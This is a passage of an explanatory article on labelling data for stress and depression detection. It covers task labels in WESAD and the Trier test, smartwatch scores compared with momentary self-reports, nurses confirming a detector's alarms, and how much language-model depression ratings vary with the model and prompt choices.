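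| Amusement | Watched eleven funny clips | 6.5 minutes | Non-stress |
| Stress | Gave a speech and did mental arithmetic | About 10 minutes | Stress |
| Rest and meditation | Rested after the stress task; did a breathing exercise after each stimulus | 10 minutes; 7 minutes each time | Not used |

The stress condition was a version of the Trier Social Stress Test. Participants had three minutes to prepare a speech about their strengths and weaknesses, then spoke for five minutes without notes to three people introduced as human-resources specialists. The researchers had told them to make the best possible impression to boost their careers. Participants then counted down from 2023 in steps of 17 for another five minutes, starting again after every mistake.

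Schmidt and colleagues used the "study protocol as ground truth" for their models. They therefore labeled every second of the task as stress, even if the participant had calmed down or was enjoying the task.

### What the participants reported

Participants also filled in questionnaires after each condition. The table gives their average scores.

| Measure | Baseline | Stress | Amusement |
|---|---|---|---|
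| Negative feelings (10 to 50) | 12.3 | 22.0 | 11.4 |
| Positive feelings (10 to 50) | 25.5 | 31.3 | 25.8 |
| Anxiety (6 to 24) | 10.8 | 18.5 | 9.3 |
| Arousal, or how activated they felt | 2.5 | 6.8 | 3.0 |
| Valence, or how pleasant they felt | 6.7 | 4.5 | 7.5 |

The task clearly raised negative feelings on average, but not equally for everyone. Scores for negative feelings had a standard deviation of 6.4 after the task, compared with 2.0 at baseline. A participant one standard deviation below the average would have scored about 16 after the task, not far above the baseline average. Positive feelings rose too, which Schmidt and colleagues attribute to people feeling energised and concentrated.

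The funny clips barely raised arousal, so WESAD's non-stress class contains hardly any excitement. A model can therefore separate the two classes just by detecting arousal, and the dataset is of little use for checking whether the model would mistake pleasant excitement for stress.

In 2018, the best classifier was 93% accurate at separating stress from non-stress in people it had not been trained on. Always answering "non-stress" would have been right 70% of the time. These figures are out of date as a measure of what models can do, but the details still help explain what a model is scored on. The researchers cut the recordings into about 133,000 overlapping windows and labelled some 40,000 of them as stress, all from 15 performances of the task. Accuracy for individual participants ranged from 82% to 100% and was weakly related to how much their self-reported feelings had changed between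 conditions.

### How many people show a cortisol response

Researchers often check whether the Trier test has worked by measuring salivary cortisol, which usually peaks 10 to 20 minutes after the task. *Stability and test-retest reliability of different hormonal stress markers* (Kexel, Kluwe-Schiavon and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier findings that cortisol doubles or triples in 70–80% of participants.

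The number of cortisol responders depends on the rule for counting them. Miller, Plessow and colleagues (2013), in *Classification criteria for distinguishing cortisol responders from nonresponders to psychosocial stress*, analysed 504 people who had taken either the Trier test or a placebo version. The usual rule, a cortisol rise of at least 2.5 nanomoles per litre, produced 16.5% false negatives. Lowering the threshold to 1.5 reduced misclassifications by 39%. In *TSST-home*, a pilot study of a home version of the test, 12 of 17 participants responded by the stricter rule and 14 by the looser one. In the placebo condition, no one responded by the stricter rule and one person did by the looser one.

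Response rates can be lower in people with mental health conditions. *The Reaction to Social Stress in Social Phobia* classed 50 of 73 healthy people as responders but only 36 of 68 people with social phobia. The patients' cortisol was already higher at rest before the test, so some may have been stressed during a period that would be labelled as rest based on the task. In *Effects of Aerobic Exercise on Cortisol Stress Reactivity*, 13 of 25 inpatients with major depression responded. WESAD's participants were probably more likely to respond, since they were healthy and mostly male. Gu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of salivary cortisol responses in the Trier Social Stress Test*, note that earlier studies found a stronger cortisol response in men. But WESAD has no cortisol measurements to confirm that its participants responded this way.

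Cortisol is also an imperfect criterion. Kexel and colleagues gave 42 people the Trier test and repeated it with 34 of them about four months later. Across several measures of how much hormones and felt stress rose during the test, correlations between the two sessions ranged from −0.15 to 0.55. Someone who doesn't respond on one day may therefore respond on another. *Machine learning-based detection of acute psychosocial stress from body posture and movements* also points out that people can be stressed without a cortisol response, so replacing task labels with cortisol labels would create new errors.

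### How weakly body and feeling agree

*Acute psychosocial stress* (Campbell and Ehlert, 2012) reviewed 49 studies that compared bodily and emotional responses to the Trier test. Only about a quarter found a significant correlation between cortisol and felt stress. Some of the others may have missed a modest correlation because they had too few participants.

A larger study points to a correlation of that kind. In *Multimodal stress assessment*, Ringgold, Burkhardt and colleagues put 105 healthy young adults through the Trier test on one day and a friendly version of it on another. Some measurements failed, so the number of people varies between comparisons. The table shows how strongly people's responses to the Trier test correlated with one another.

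| Responses compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Cortisol and felt stress | 0.26 |
| Heart rate and felt stress | 0.15 to 0.20, not statistically significant |
| Cortisol and heart rate | 0.53 to 0.56 |

A correlation of 0.26 means that felt stress accounts for about 7% of the variation in cortisol responses. Unreliable measurement probably lowers the correlation. If the cortisol response had a reliability of 0.50 and the questionnaire 0.85, the true correlation would be 0.40 by the formula given earlier. Timing matters too, because participants rated their stress before and after the task, but felt stress peaks during it.

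The task can have a strong average effect despite these weak correlations. *Multi-systemic evaluation of biological and emotional responses* (Man, Shao and colleagues) combined 61 studies of the Trier test and found that cortisol and negative mood were the most sensitive markers. The task raises both in most people, but the people whose cortisol rises most are often not the ones who feel worst. A task label can therefore distinguish the test from rest much better than it can identify who is most stressed.

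### Stress that starts early or ends late

A task label also assumes that stress begins and ends with the task. Abdel-Ghaffar, Galatzer-Levy and colleagues tested this assumption in *Passive Measurement of Autonomic Arousal in Real-World Settings* (2025), while developing a stress algorithm for Fitbit watches. They gave 45 Google employees an online Trier test and labelled the recordings in two ways. The traditional labels counted the preparation and the task as stress, and the baseline and recovery periods as non-stress. For the second set, the researchers looked through the signals and marked the minutes that seemed to show a burst of bodily arousal, whichever period they fell in.

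They found such bursts during the baseline, at varying points during the preparation and the task, and well into recovery. They marked 74 bursts, covering 41% of the minutes. A model trained and tested on the traditional labels had an AUC of 0.87, compared with 0.79 for one that used the hand-marked bursts. The team still chose the second model for the watch because the first had mostly learned slow shifts in the signals from one period to the next.

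This is good evidence that a higher score can come from an easier label, but weaker evidence that the hand-marked labels are right, because the researchers made them from the same signals the model received. A burst caused by excitement or a sudden noise could look identical to one caused by stress. Participants rated how stressed they felt only three times during the session, which was enough to show that the test had worked on average but not to check the labels for individual minutes.

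### Speaking, standing and the order of events

WESAD participants spoke during the stress task but not while reading magazines or watching clips. Speaking changes how people breathe, and breathing was the most informative chest signal, with an accuracy of 88% when used alone. The most important feature was the variation in the length of a participant's out-breaths. Schmidt and colleagues acknowledge that their classifiers may partly have learned to recognise speech. They ruled out movement as the whole explanation because models using only movement data were at most 74% accurate. This doesn't rule out speech, since people can talk while keeping fairly still.

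Suppose that a quarter of the participants had no cortisol response. A perfect detector of cortisol responses would then miss a quarter of the stress windows. Because stress windows make up 30% of the data, its accuracy would be 92.5%. A device that detected only talking could be more accurate.

The friendly version of the Trier test reduces this problem. In Ringgold and colleagues' study, participants gave a speech and did arithmetic in both versions, but in the friendly one the panel was warm and the sums were easy. Heart rate was about 7 beats a minute higher in the standard test than in the friendly one. Alpha-amylase, a salivary enzyme that increases with bodily arousal, rose by similar amounts in both. Yet participants reported feeling less stressed after the friendly version than before it. A model that learned to recognise arousal or speech from WESAD could easily label the friendly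 version as stress.

The study of posture and movement mentioned above used the friendly test as its non-stress class, so participants talked in both classes. The paper still describes the labels as a simplification, because stress varies by degree.

Posture matters almost as much as the panel's attitude. Ringgold and colleagues had half their participants stand and half sit, and the standing group's heart rates were about 6 beats a minute higher. In WESAD, roughly half the participants stood in each condition, so posture should not bias the overall comparison between classes. But it can still distort the comparison for one person, such as someone who sat reading a magazine and then stood to give the speech.

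Schmidt and colleagues also varied the order of the stress and amusement conditions, but the baseline always came first. Any gradual change during a session, such as skin warming under a sensor, could therefore help a model recognise the baseline. Wrist temperature was the third most important feature in the two-class and three-class tasks. Such drift could explain this, although stress itself can also change skin temperature. The same risk exists in *Extending Stress Detection Reproducibility to Consumer Wearable Sensors* (2025), where every session began with ten minutes of rest followed by three stressful tasks. The researchers randomised only the order of the first two tasks.

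### Ulm-TSST: the same task with outside raters

WESAD gives every second of a Trier test the same label, but labels in the Ulm-TSST dataset change during the test. Ulm-TSST contains recordings of 110 German speakers. The MuSe challenges, a series of competitions in recognising emotion from several kinds of signal, used a subset of these recordings. Each participant in the subset gave a five-minute speech to two interviewers who did not react. Three outside raters continuously scored each speaker's arousal and valence, producing two values a second.

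The raters agreed poorly, with an average correlation of 0.17 between their arousal scores (Baird, Schumann and colleagues, 2021, *A Physiologically-Adapted Gold Standard for Arousal during Stress*). All the speakers were doing the same stressful task, so the raters had to notice small changes rather than tell stress from rest. Speakers may also have hidden their nerves to impress the interviewers. Ringgold and colleagues found that facial movements did not improve predictions of cortisol, heart rate or felt stress, so the raters' scores might not have tracked those responses even if they had agreed.

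The competition organisers dropped the rater who agreed least with the others and used the speaker's skin conductance instead, according to *Accommodating Missing Modalities in Time-Continuous Multimodal Emotion Recognition* (2023). The resulting arousal label combines human ratings with a sensor reading. However, a later paper, *Exploiting Diverse Feature for Multimodal Sentiment Analysis* (2023), describes the "physiological arousal" label in the 2023 challenge as the combined ratings of three annotators and doesn't mention a sensor.

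Baird and colleagues compared several such mixtures on 53 speakers by training models to predict each label from the speakers' voices, faces and words. The table gives the highest test score for four of the labels. The score is a correlation that also penalises errors in average level and spread.

| Signals combined in the label | Average agreement among them | Best test score |
|---|---|---|
| Three raters | 0.17 | 0.51 |
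| Two raters and skin conductance | 0.23 | 0.51 |
| Three raters, skin conductance and heart rate | 0.12 | 0.62 |
| Skin conductance, heart rate and breathing | 0.20 | 0.58 |

Models were best at predicting the label that combined the signals that agreed least. Baird and colleagues suggest that adding bodily signals may make a label smoother, and a smoother label is easier to predict whether or not it measures arousal better. The test set had only 11 speakers, and each score is the best of eight combinations of inputs, so small differences between scores mean little. Even a large improvement would not show that a combined label was closer to what the speakers felt, because nobody compared the labels with the speakers' own ratings.

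### Moving models between datasets

A model that had learned signs of stress, and not the quirks of one protocol, should also work on other datasets. Singh and colleagues tested this across their 19 datasets, but they first had to convert the labels. They classified every recording as high or low arousal and as pleasant or unpleasant feeling. If a dataset had no suitable ratings, they inferred the class from the task or other information. They therefore tested whether models could recognise broad emotional categories, not stress specifically.

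Models trained on expert-annotated data had an F1 of 0.72 on datasets labelled by task or stimulus and 0.76 on datasets labelled by self-report. These scores are close, but the effect of the label cannot be separated from the effects of the situation and the device, because the expert-annotated data came from one dataset of 38 people in digital job interviews. When the researchers instead grouped datasets by device, models trained on data from laboratory equipment had an F1 of 0.73 on recordings from the Empatica E4, the wristband used in WESAD, and 0.81 on those from custom wearables.

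Scores of this size can also overstate how well a model performs. If the F1 refers to the high-arousal class alone, a model that always predicted "high" would reach 0.72 wherever 56% of the recordings were in that class. The datasets with task labels also differ greatly in content. One includes jumping and running, and another includes aerobic exercise. A model that did well on both a job interview and a run might be detecting bodily activation, which is useful but not specific to stress.

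*An Overview of Stress Analysis Based on Physiological Signals* (Chatzaki and Tsiknakis, 2025) identifies 32 open datasets suitable for stress research and lists differences in experimental design, sensors and labelling among the field's unsolved problems. Combining datasets would give models data from more people, but it would not remove a confound that most of the protocols share, such as starting with quiet rest.

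### What a task label does well

The main advantage of a task label is that the experimenter knows when the task started and stopped. Questionnaires provide only occasional readings, and *Stress Detection from Multimodal Wearable Sensor Data* (2025) describes them as subjective and impractical in everyday life. A task label doesn't depend on participants' answers. It is also independent of the sensor data, unlike the hand-marked bursts in the Fitbit study, so a model cannot score well just by repeating the labeling rule.

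The other strength is experimental control. People who report stress in ordinary life may also be walking, drinking coffee or arguing, so an observer can't tell whether stress or something else changed their heart rate. In a laboratory, the researcher can control these other activities. Dickerson and Kemeny (2004), in *Acute Stressors and Cortisol Responses*, analysed 208 laboratory studies and found that demanding tasks raised cortisol if participants could not control the outcome or if others could judge them negatively. The Trier test has both features, so there is good reason to believe it causes stress in most people.

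How much the labels benefit from laboratory control depends on the comparison condition. WESAD supports the claim that a model can distinguish a Trier test from quiet reading or funny videos in healthy young adults. To test for social stress in particular, researchers could use a friendly version of the Trier test as the comparison, keep posture the same and vary the order of the conditions. They could also ask participants how stressed they felt during each part of the task, although this would interrupt it. Even then, a model would need separate testing before anyone relied on it in daily life, because no experimenter decides when stress begins there.

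## Stress and mood reports collected in daily life

Outside the laboratory, researchers usually have to ask people when they feel stressed. In momentary self-report, also called ecological momentary assessment, a phone prompts participants several times a day to answer a short question about how they feel. Each answer becomes a label for the sensor data recorded around that time. The method covers everyday stress, which may differ from the stress of a laboratory task such as giving a speech to a panel. But researchers don't control what participants are doing, and they must decide which stretch of data each answer describes.

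### From a rating to a label

A researcher turns answers into labels using a window, which selects the sensor data that go with each answer, and a cut-off, which converts the rating into a class. Suppose the night-shift worker rates her stress from 1 to 7 at five prompts on a day off, and has a ten-minute argument on the phone at 15:20. Her average rating over the past few weeks is 2.4.

| Prompt | Rating | Fixed cut-off (4 or more) | Personal cut-off (above 2.4) |
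|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | 2 | Non-stress | Non-stress |
| 13:00 | 3 | Non-stress | Stress |
| 16:00 | 5 | Stress | Stress |
| 19:00 | 3 | Non-stress | Stress |
| 22:00 | 1 | Non-stress | Non-stress |

The next table shows how much of her day counts as stress if the window ends at each prompt.

| Window length | Fixed cut-off | Personal cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 45 minutes |
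| 1 hour | 1 hour | 3 hours |
| 4 hours | 4 hours | 10 hours |

The same five answers therefore produce anything from 15 minutes to 10 hours of data labelled "stress". The 15-minute window before the 16:00 prompt does not include the argument. The one-hour window includes it and 50 minutes of other activity. Four-hour windows overlap, so two hours of her day get both labels under either cut-off. With the fixed cut-off, those two hours include the argument, which is "stress" in the 16:00 window and "non-stress" in the 19:00 one.

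A personal cut-off allows for differences in how people use the scale, since one person's 3 may mean the same as another's 5. But it hides real differences in stress, because someone who has been under strain for a month would get about as many non-stress labels as someone who has been relaxed. It also requires past ratings, which a new app user does not have.

The wording of the question can also create a mismatch between the period participants describe and the one researchers assign to their ratings. In *Neural sensitivity to peer rejection predicts depressive symptoms and daily mood*, a study of adolescents, participants received a prompt at noon asking how they had been feeling "over the last day", meaning the 24 hours before the prompt. They could answer until 11:59 p.m. Half answered within about 15 minutes, but the average delay was 78 minutes because some took hours. A teenager who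 answered at 10 p.m. would have had to ignore everything since noon to rate the intended period.

### Telling people apart or telling moments apart

Ratings differ between people and also within the same person over time. A model can predict who reports more stress without predicting when each person reports it. Suppose Ana reports stress at 8 of 10 prompts and Ben at 2 of 10. A model that always answers "stress" for Ana and "non-stress" for Ben is right 16 times out of 20 and has an AUC of 0.80. But its AUC for each person separately is 0.5, because it gives the same answer for that person's stressful and calm moments.

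Such a model would be useless for an app meant to send help at the right moment. It would also fail on new people if it had only learned to recognise Ana's and Ben's resting heart rates. Leakage between the training and test data would hide this failure. Researchers can expose it by testing on new people and reporting accuracy within each person.

Measures also tend to agree better on people's averages than on single days. *Evaluating Large Language Model–Derived Outputs as Psychological Measures* compared language-model ratings of daily texts with scores from LIWC, a program that counts words in psychological categories. For sadness, the correlation was 0.48 for single days and 0.60 for people's averages over 15 days. For anger, it rose from 0.65 to 0.75. For anxiety, it was close to zero either way. Averaging removes some random error, so a correlation between averages overstates how well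 a measure would track a person's changes from day to day.

### A smartwatch score and felt stress in 730 students

*Associations Between Ecological Momentary Assessment and Passive Sensor Data* (Siepe, Tutunji and colleagues, 2025) compared a commercial stress score with momentary ratings. Students in the Netherlands wore a Garmin watch for 85 days and answered four prompts a day. They rated "I feel stressed right now" from 1 to 7. Every three minutes, the watch calculated a stress score from 0 to 100 based on heart rate, variation in the time between heartbeats, and activity.

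The main analysis averaged the watch scores over the 30 minutes around each prompt, 15 before and 15 after. It separated differences within and between people as follows:

watch score = baseline + *b*₁ × (rating − person's average rating) + *b*₂ × person's average rating + effect of time of day + error

The within-person effect, *b*₁, is how much the watch score rises when someone reports one point more stress than they usually do. The between-person effect, *b*₂, shows whether people who report more stress on average also have higher watch scores. In the model, the baseline and *b*₂ could vary from person to person. The team ran similar models for tiredness and sleep. The table gives the within-person results, where a standardised effect can be read roughly like a correlation.

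| Self-report | Watch measure | Students | Change in watch measure per point | Standardised effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stress now | Stress score | 730 | +0.49 points | 0.026 |
| Tiredness now | "Body battery" (energy) score | 781 | −1.55 points | −0.082 |
| Sleep quality last night | Sleep duration | 709 | +20 minutes | 0.26 |

Going from the lowest stress rating to the highest would raise the watch score by only about 3 points out of 100. By comparison, the score was nearly 23 points higher at the evening prompt than at the morning one. The between-person effect was also small (0.56 points) and not statistically significant.

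A standardised effect of 0.026 is of almost no use for classification. If ratings and scores were normally distributed, the watch score would separate the more stressful half of a typical student's moments from the less stressful half with an AUC of about 0.51. The link between ratings and scores varied between students, with an average of 0.49 and a standard deviation of 1.29. If these effects are normally distributed, as in the model, the link was negative for about 35% of students. Even for a student whose link was two standard deviations above average, the AUC would be only about 0.58.

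The ratings and time of day together explained 13% of the variation in watch scores, but the ratings alone explained 0.1%. A study that reported only the 13% might seem to show that the watch tracks felt stress to some extent.

The link stayed weak across all the time windows tested. Siepe and colleagues tried five window lengths, from 15 minutes to 4 hours, placed before, around or after the prompt. The within-person effect ranged from 0.17 to 0.67 points across the 15 combinations. Using the highest watch scores in each window instead of the average raised the mean effect only from 0.46 to 0.59.

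### Faulty watch or different kinds of stress

Leiden University (2025) wrote in its summary of the study that it is "questionable whether smartwatches are accurate" about fatigue and stress. The article is more cautious, stating that the results do not show that the stress score is incorrect, because the watch and the question may measure different things.

Some evidence casts doubt on the Garmin watch's stress score. Its algorithm is proprietary, and about 57% of all scores were between 0 and 25, the range that Garmin labels as rest, with a cluster at exactly 25. Siepe and colleagues speculate that the company may want to avoid telling users too often that they are stressed. *Assessing Stress Level Scores Against Wearables-Driven Physiological Measurements* (2025) found that heart rate was more strongly associated with self-reported stress than Garmin's score was. The calculation may therefore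 lose information that the sensor picked up.

The question also has weaknesses. It is a single item, and students' ratings averaged only 2.4 out of 7, which left little room for differences at the bottom of the scale.

But random error in the two measures is unlikely to explain the whole result. Suppose the true correlation were 0.20, the top of the range that Ringgold and colleagues found for heart rate and felt stress in the laboratory. By the formula given earlier, the product of the reliabilities of the watch score and the question would have to be (0.026 / 0.20)², or about 0.017. If the question had a reliability of 0.50, the watch score's reliability would be about 0.03, so almost all of its variation would be random error. Random error would not make the score rise so regularly after the morning prompt.

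More likely, the score mostly reflects bodily arousal from causes other than stress, such as excitement. Siepe and colleagues cite a study in which stress scores from the same model of watch rose after vaccination, even in people who reported no side effects.

Chatzaki and Tsiknakis argue that bodily signals are less open to conscious control and subjective bias than questionnaires. This is an advantage for measuring the bodily response, but it does not make bodily signals a better measure of feelings. A developer who trains a model on watch scores cannot claim that the model detects felt stress.

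The study provides less evidence about people with depression because it excluded students who had moderate or severe symptoms at the start or were in treatment. Among participants, the severity of depressive symptoms did not noticeably change the link between the watch data and the ratings.

### Nurses who confirmed a detector's alarms

*A multimodal sensor dataset for continuous stress detection of nurses* (Hosseini, Gottumukkala and colleagues, 2022) contains 1,250 hours of data from 15 female hospital nurses who wore an Empatica wristband for about a week during the COVID-19 pandemic. Nurses on a busy ward cannot keep stopping to answer a phone, so the researchers used a model to look for stress in their heart rate, skin temperature and skin conductance. They had trained the model on AffectiveRoad, a dataset of ten drivers.

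The model gave overlapping ten-second windows a score of 0 (no stress), 1 (low) or 2 (high). Another algorithm divided each shift into sessions at points where these scores changed. If a session's average was above 0.65, the system flagged it as stressful. After the shift, nurses received a list of the flagged sessions with their times and said whether they had felt stressed during each one. If many sessions were flagged, the researchers asked only about the six longest.

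The model, which had been trained on drivers, flagged 359 events lasting 171 hours in total. Nurses confirmed 199, rejected 46 and did not respond about the other 114. They confirmed 81% of the events they answered about, but the share of all flagged events that were stressful would be 55% if the unanswered ones were all false alarms and 87% if they were all stressful. The share confirmed also varied greatly between nurses. One confirmed 25 of 26 events, while another confirmed 9 of the 20 she answered about.

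These figures estimate the model's positive predictive value, not its sensitivity. Nurses could press a button on the wristband to report stress that the model had missed, but none did. The model is unlikely to have detected every stressful moment in a pandemic ward, so the nurses were probably too busy to press the button or forgot. Researchers therefore can't assume that the other 1,079 hours were calm.

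The survey may also have led nurses to agree with the detector, since its questions were about events the detector had already identified as stressful. The labels are not fully independent of the detector either, because Hosseini and colleagues used early survey answers to check its thresholds. A new model should at least beat the rule of treating every flagged event as stressful, which would be right for 81% of the events with survey answers.

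Memory is another source of error. The researchers had planned to alert nurses an hour after each event, but moved the questions to the end of the shift because of the pandemic workload. A nurse might then have had to recall how she felt seven hours earlier, with several other emergencies in between. The researchers acknowledge this but point out that many workplace surveys ask about a whole month or quarter. Prompting people several times a day, as in the WorkStress3D dataset, shortens the delay but interrupts them more often.

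In *Identifying stress-relevant events in everyday nursing practice using psychophysiological outcomes*, Michels, Rominger and colleagues (2026) had trained observers follow nurses at a German hospital through an eight-hour shift, record what happened and rate from 1 to 10 how stressed each nurse looked. The nurses therefore didn't have to recall their stress later or interrupt their work to report it. The analysis covered 1,617 events and up to 85 nurses, most of whom also provided heart data from a chest sensor.

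Observers gave their lowest stress ratings during positive events, such as a patient saying thank you. Variation in the time between heartbeats, measured with a chest sensor, did not differ significantly between positive events and the other kinds. The difficulty of telling pleasant moments from stressful ones may therefore not be limited to consumer watches.

The same observer recorded the event and rated the nurse's stress, so knowing that a patient had just thanked the nurse could have lowered the rating. Michels and colleagues tried to prevent this by telling observers to judge only visible behaviour, such as hurried movements or a tense voice, but a nurse who hides her stress well would still get a low rating.

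### When people do not answer

Siepe and colleagues excluded 463 of their 1,193 students (39%) from the stress analysis because they had fewer than a quarter of the possible data points. Most of those excluded had too few answers and too little watch data. Among the remaining students, the typical student missed 33% of the stress questions, and the watch had no valid stress score for 42% of prompts. If the two kinds of gap were unrelated, only about 39% of prompts would have both an answer and a score. Some of the watch data is missing because the watch does not calculate a stress score during exercise.

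Missing answers bias the data most when people skip prompts because they are stressed. Suppose a phone prompts someone 100 times, including 20 times when they are stressed. They answer 8 of those 20 prompts and 64 of the other 80. Stress then makes up 11% of their answers instead of 20%. If they skip prompts at the worst moments, those moments will be missing from both the training and test data. A model's measured accuracy could then be high even if it misses the episodes that matter most.

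Missing answers of this kind could also have weakened the link between watch scores and ratings in the student study by removing some of the highest ratings. Comparing watch scores at answered and unanswered prompts would not show whether this happened, because the scores reflect felt stress so poorly. At the end of each day, researchers could ask participants about the prompts they missed, but the answers would depend on memory.

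### From daily behaviour to depression

Datasets on depression often use phones to record behaviour over weeks. GLOBEM pairs phone and Fitbit data with depression questionnaires over several years. *Stress and Emotion Open Access Data* (Ometov, Mezina and colleagues, 2025) lists GLOBEM's signals as location, screen use, calls, nearby Bluetooth and Wi-Fi devices, steps, periods of sitting, and sleep. The label is a yes-or-no class for depression.

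A questionnaire that covers two weeks gives one label for 14 days of behaviour. That label will not fit every day, just as a label for a whole interview will not fit every short clip, so it is safer to summarise the whole period and predict one label for it. Ometov and colleagues note a similar limit in Tesserae, a study of office workers that collected stress labels too infrequently to show changes within a day.

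Researchers with data from several years can test a model more rigorously by training it on some years and testing it on another. Suppose most students in one year fill in the questionnaire just before exams. A model might learn that late nights in the library go with high scores, then fail in a year when students fill it in after a holiday. Randomly dividing the data from a single year would not reveal this failure. To test the model on new people as well, researchers would need to remove anyone who took part in more than one year from either the training or the test data.

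Phone signals can be ambiguous even when the label is sound. Ometov and colleagues warn that the quality of GLOBEM's data varies with how people use their devices. A phone left on a desk all day produces much the same data as one whose owner stayed at home. In *Measuring activation during behavioral activation therapy*, a study of adolescents with anhedonia (a reduced ability to feel pleasure), those who visited more places and spent less time at home reported being more active. Distance from home was unrelated to their reports, so a model that used distance as a sign of withdrawal would have been wrong about many of them.

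The same review could mislead readers about which datasets come from daily life. Its table entry for WESAD lists smartwatch and phone recordings made in the field, although Schmidt and colleagues describe only laboratory sessions.

It can be unclear whether a model predicts a mood or a disorder. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Smartphones and Teen Depression* (2026) reports that language models can analyse what teenagers type on their phones and predict depressed moods within days. Because the forecast covers days, the label is probably one that changes quickly, such as a daily mood rating, rather than a diagnosis. Yet the study's leader, Isaac Treves, hopes that an app based on this work could "prevent depressive episodes".

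A teenager can feel low on Thursday because of an argument and be fine by Saturday, so a low mood is not necessarily part of a depressive episode. Accurate predictions of daily ratings would support sending a teenager a helpful message before a bad day, but researchers would need diagnostic interviews in the following weeks to show that a model can predict episodes. Even for daily mood, they should compare the model's predictions with a baseline that repeats the teenager's last rating, since people who feel low today are often still low tomorrow.

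## Language models as raters of depression

People who stop answering questionnaires may still talk to a chatbot or a therapist. A language model can rate their depression from a transcript, which gives researchers a label without another questionnaire. The rating depends on the model and the wording of the prompt as well as the transcript.

### How one researcher made 880 raters

In *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, Baihan Lin of the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai gave the 189 DAIC-WOZ interviews to 11 open models, which anyone can download. The largest had 21 billion parameters. Lin treated each combination of a model and a set of choices about how to use it as a separate rater.

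The five instructions were to fill in the PHQ-8 on the participant's behalf, to rate the participant as an experienced psychiatrist would, to count only symptoms the participant had explicitly reported, to answer as the participant would, or to use indirect cues such as tone and avoidance. The model read either the participant's words alone or both sides of the conversation.

Each model then rated the eight symptoms one at a time, answering with digits (0 to 3), with letters (A for "not at all" to D for "nearly every day") or with the same letters in reverse order. Lin read off the probability the model gave to every option instead of having it write out an answer. If a model gave 60% to a score of 1 and 40% to a score of 2, one scoring rule took the likelier answer (1) and the other took the average (1.4). Five instructions, three answer formats and two scoring rules make 30 combinations,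 and asking directly for a total from 0 to 24 added ten more. With 11 models and two versions of the transcript, there were 11 × 2 × 40 = 880 raters.

Lin finalized the main analysis before comparing any output with the participants' PHQ-8 scores, and later repeated the analysis on the 86 newer interviews in E-DAIC.

### How much of a score comes from the rater

Lin calculated how much each source contributed to the variance in scores from the 330 raters that summed average symptom ratings. The last column converts each source's share into a standard deviation in PHQ-8 points.

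| Source of variation | Share of variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of model | 30.0% | 2.6 |
| Models reacting differently to the answer format | 15.8% | 1.9 |
| Stable differences between participants | 10.5% | 1.6 |
| Models differing about particular participants | 8.1% | 1.4 |
| Instruction | 7.7% | 1.3 |
| Answer format | 5.9% | 1.2 |
| Everything else | 22.0% | – |

Replacing the model therefore tended to change a score more than replacing the patient did. Even counting every component that involves the participant, the participant's share is only 31%. In the newer interviews, the shares were 26.2% for the model and 13.0% for stable differences between people.

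These figures depend on which models Lin included as raters. Lin deliberately chose a broad set, including some very small models, which performed poorly. When Lin left out one developer's models at a time, the choice of model still explained 1.9 to 6.3 times as much variance as the participants did.

Differences between raters would also matter less than the table suggests in a clinic that used a single rater for everyone. If that rater scores everybody three points too high, the order of the patients stays the same. Stable differences between people make up about a third (10.5 of 31) of the variance that can change the order. The remaining two thirds of the total variance doesn't affect the order, but it matters when the clinic compares scores with a fixed cut-off, switches to another model or compares its patients with another clinic's.

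### Why similar raters flag 24 or 80 people in 100

Suppose one rater gives four people scores of 4, 7, 9 and 13, and another gives the same people 8, 11, 13 and 17. The two raters have the same AUC, because AUC depends only on how the scores rank people. But with a cut-off of 10, the first rater flags one person and the second flags three.

The table shows how typical versions of two models would rate 100 people like those in DAIC-WOZ, 30 of whom screen positive on questionnaires they filled out themselves. Lin found real pairs of models like this.

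| | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| People flagged | 24 | 80 |
| Positive screens found | 16 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| False alarms | 8 | 51 |

These two models have similar AUCs and differ mainly in their offset, the average number of points by which a rater's scores exceed people's own. A paper that reported only AUC would miss this difference. Near the middle of the range, each extra point flagged about 13 more people in 100.

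Small changes to the request could shift the offset. When Lin reversed the answer letters, so that A meant "nearly every day", the share of people flagged from the same interviews changed by a median of 21 percentage points, and by 85 in one model. The models probably favoured certain letters whatever the question. Reversing the letters also made the ranking worse. The median AUC was 0.66, compared with 0.71 for the usual letters and 0.78 for digits, so a team could avoid much of this problem by using digits.

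Telling raters to count only reported symptoms lowered the median flagged share by 27 points, but it also changes the task. If the night-shift worker told the interviewer about her sleep, tiredness and concentration but not her appetite, a rater that followed the instruction perfectly would give her 9 instead of 12 and not flag her.

No participant received the same verdict from all 880 raters, because at least one rater flagged everybody and another flagged nobody. Disagreement among the better raters is more informative. Two random raters with AUCs of at least 0.70 disagreed on 40% of participants. Among the 75 raters whose AUC, sensitivity and specificity all reached 0.70, the figure was 12%, but Lin could identify those raters only by using the participants' questionnaire scores.

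### What 40 labelled people can repair

A clinic could correct a rater's offset by giving some patients a questionnaire and adjusting the cut-off to match their scores. Lin simulated this by drawing 40 participants at random, using their PHQ-8 scores to select and adjust the raters, and testing them on the remaining participants. The table gives averages over 200 draws for three adjustment methods. Sensitivities are medians across raters.

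| Rule | Two raters disagree | Accuracy | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original cut-off of 10 | 40% | 61% | 83% |
| Flag the same share as the questionnaire | 20% | 75% | 56% |
| Convert scores with a linear formula | 16% | 75% | 42% |
| Find at least 80% of the labelled positives | 27% | 68% | 78% |

Matching the share of people flagged halved the disagreement and raised accuracy to 75%, which is modest because flagging nobody would be right for about 70% of these people. Raters that flagged nobody would also never disagree, so low disagreement is not enough on its own. The linear formula produced the least disagreement in the table but missed more than half of the positive screens.

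The remaining disagreement is about who is most depressed, and moving a cut-off cannot settle it because that does not change how each rater ranks people. Lin selected the 57 participants scored highest by each of the better raters, matching the number who screened positive. Two raters differed on 18% of the 189 participants, or about 34 people, so each list included about 17 people who were not on the other. If a clinic had 57 assessment appointments to offer, nearly a third would go to different people depending on which software it used.

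An adjustment may also fail in a new setting. In the newer interviews, 34% of people screened positive. When Lin subtracted the offsets measured in the original interviews from the scores for the newer ones, the median share flagged fell to 23%. Cut-offs chosen to match the share flagged transferred better, flagging 37%. Lin added these tests after seeing the main results, so they are exploratory.

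The study's accuracy figures are all based on self-report scores rather than diagnoses. This weakness does not affect the disagreement figures, because when two raters disagree about whether someone is depressed, one of them must be wrong.

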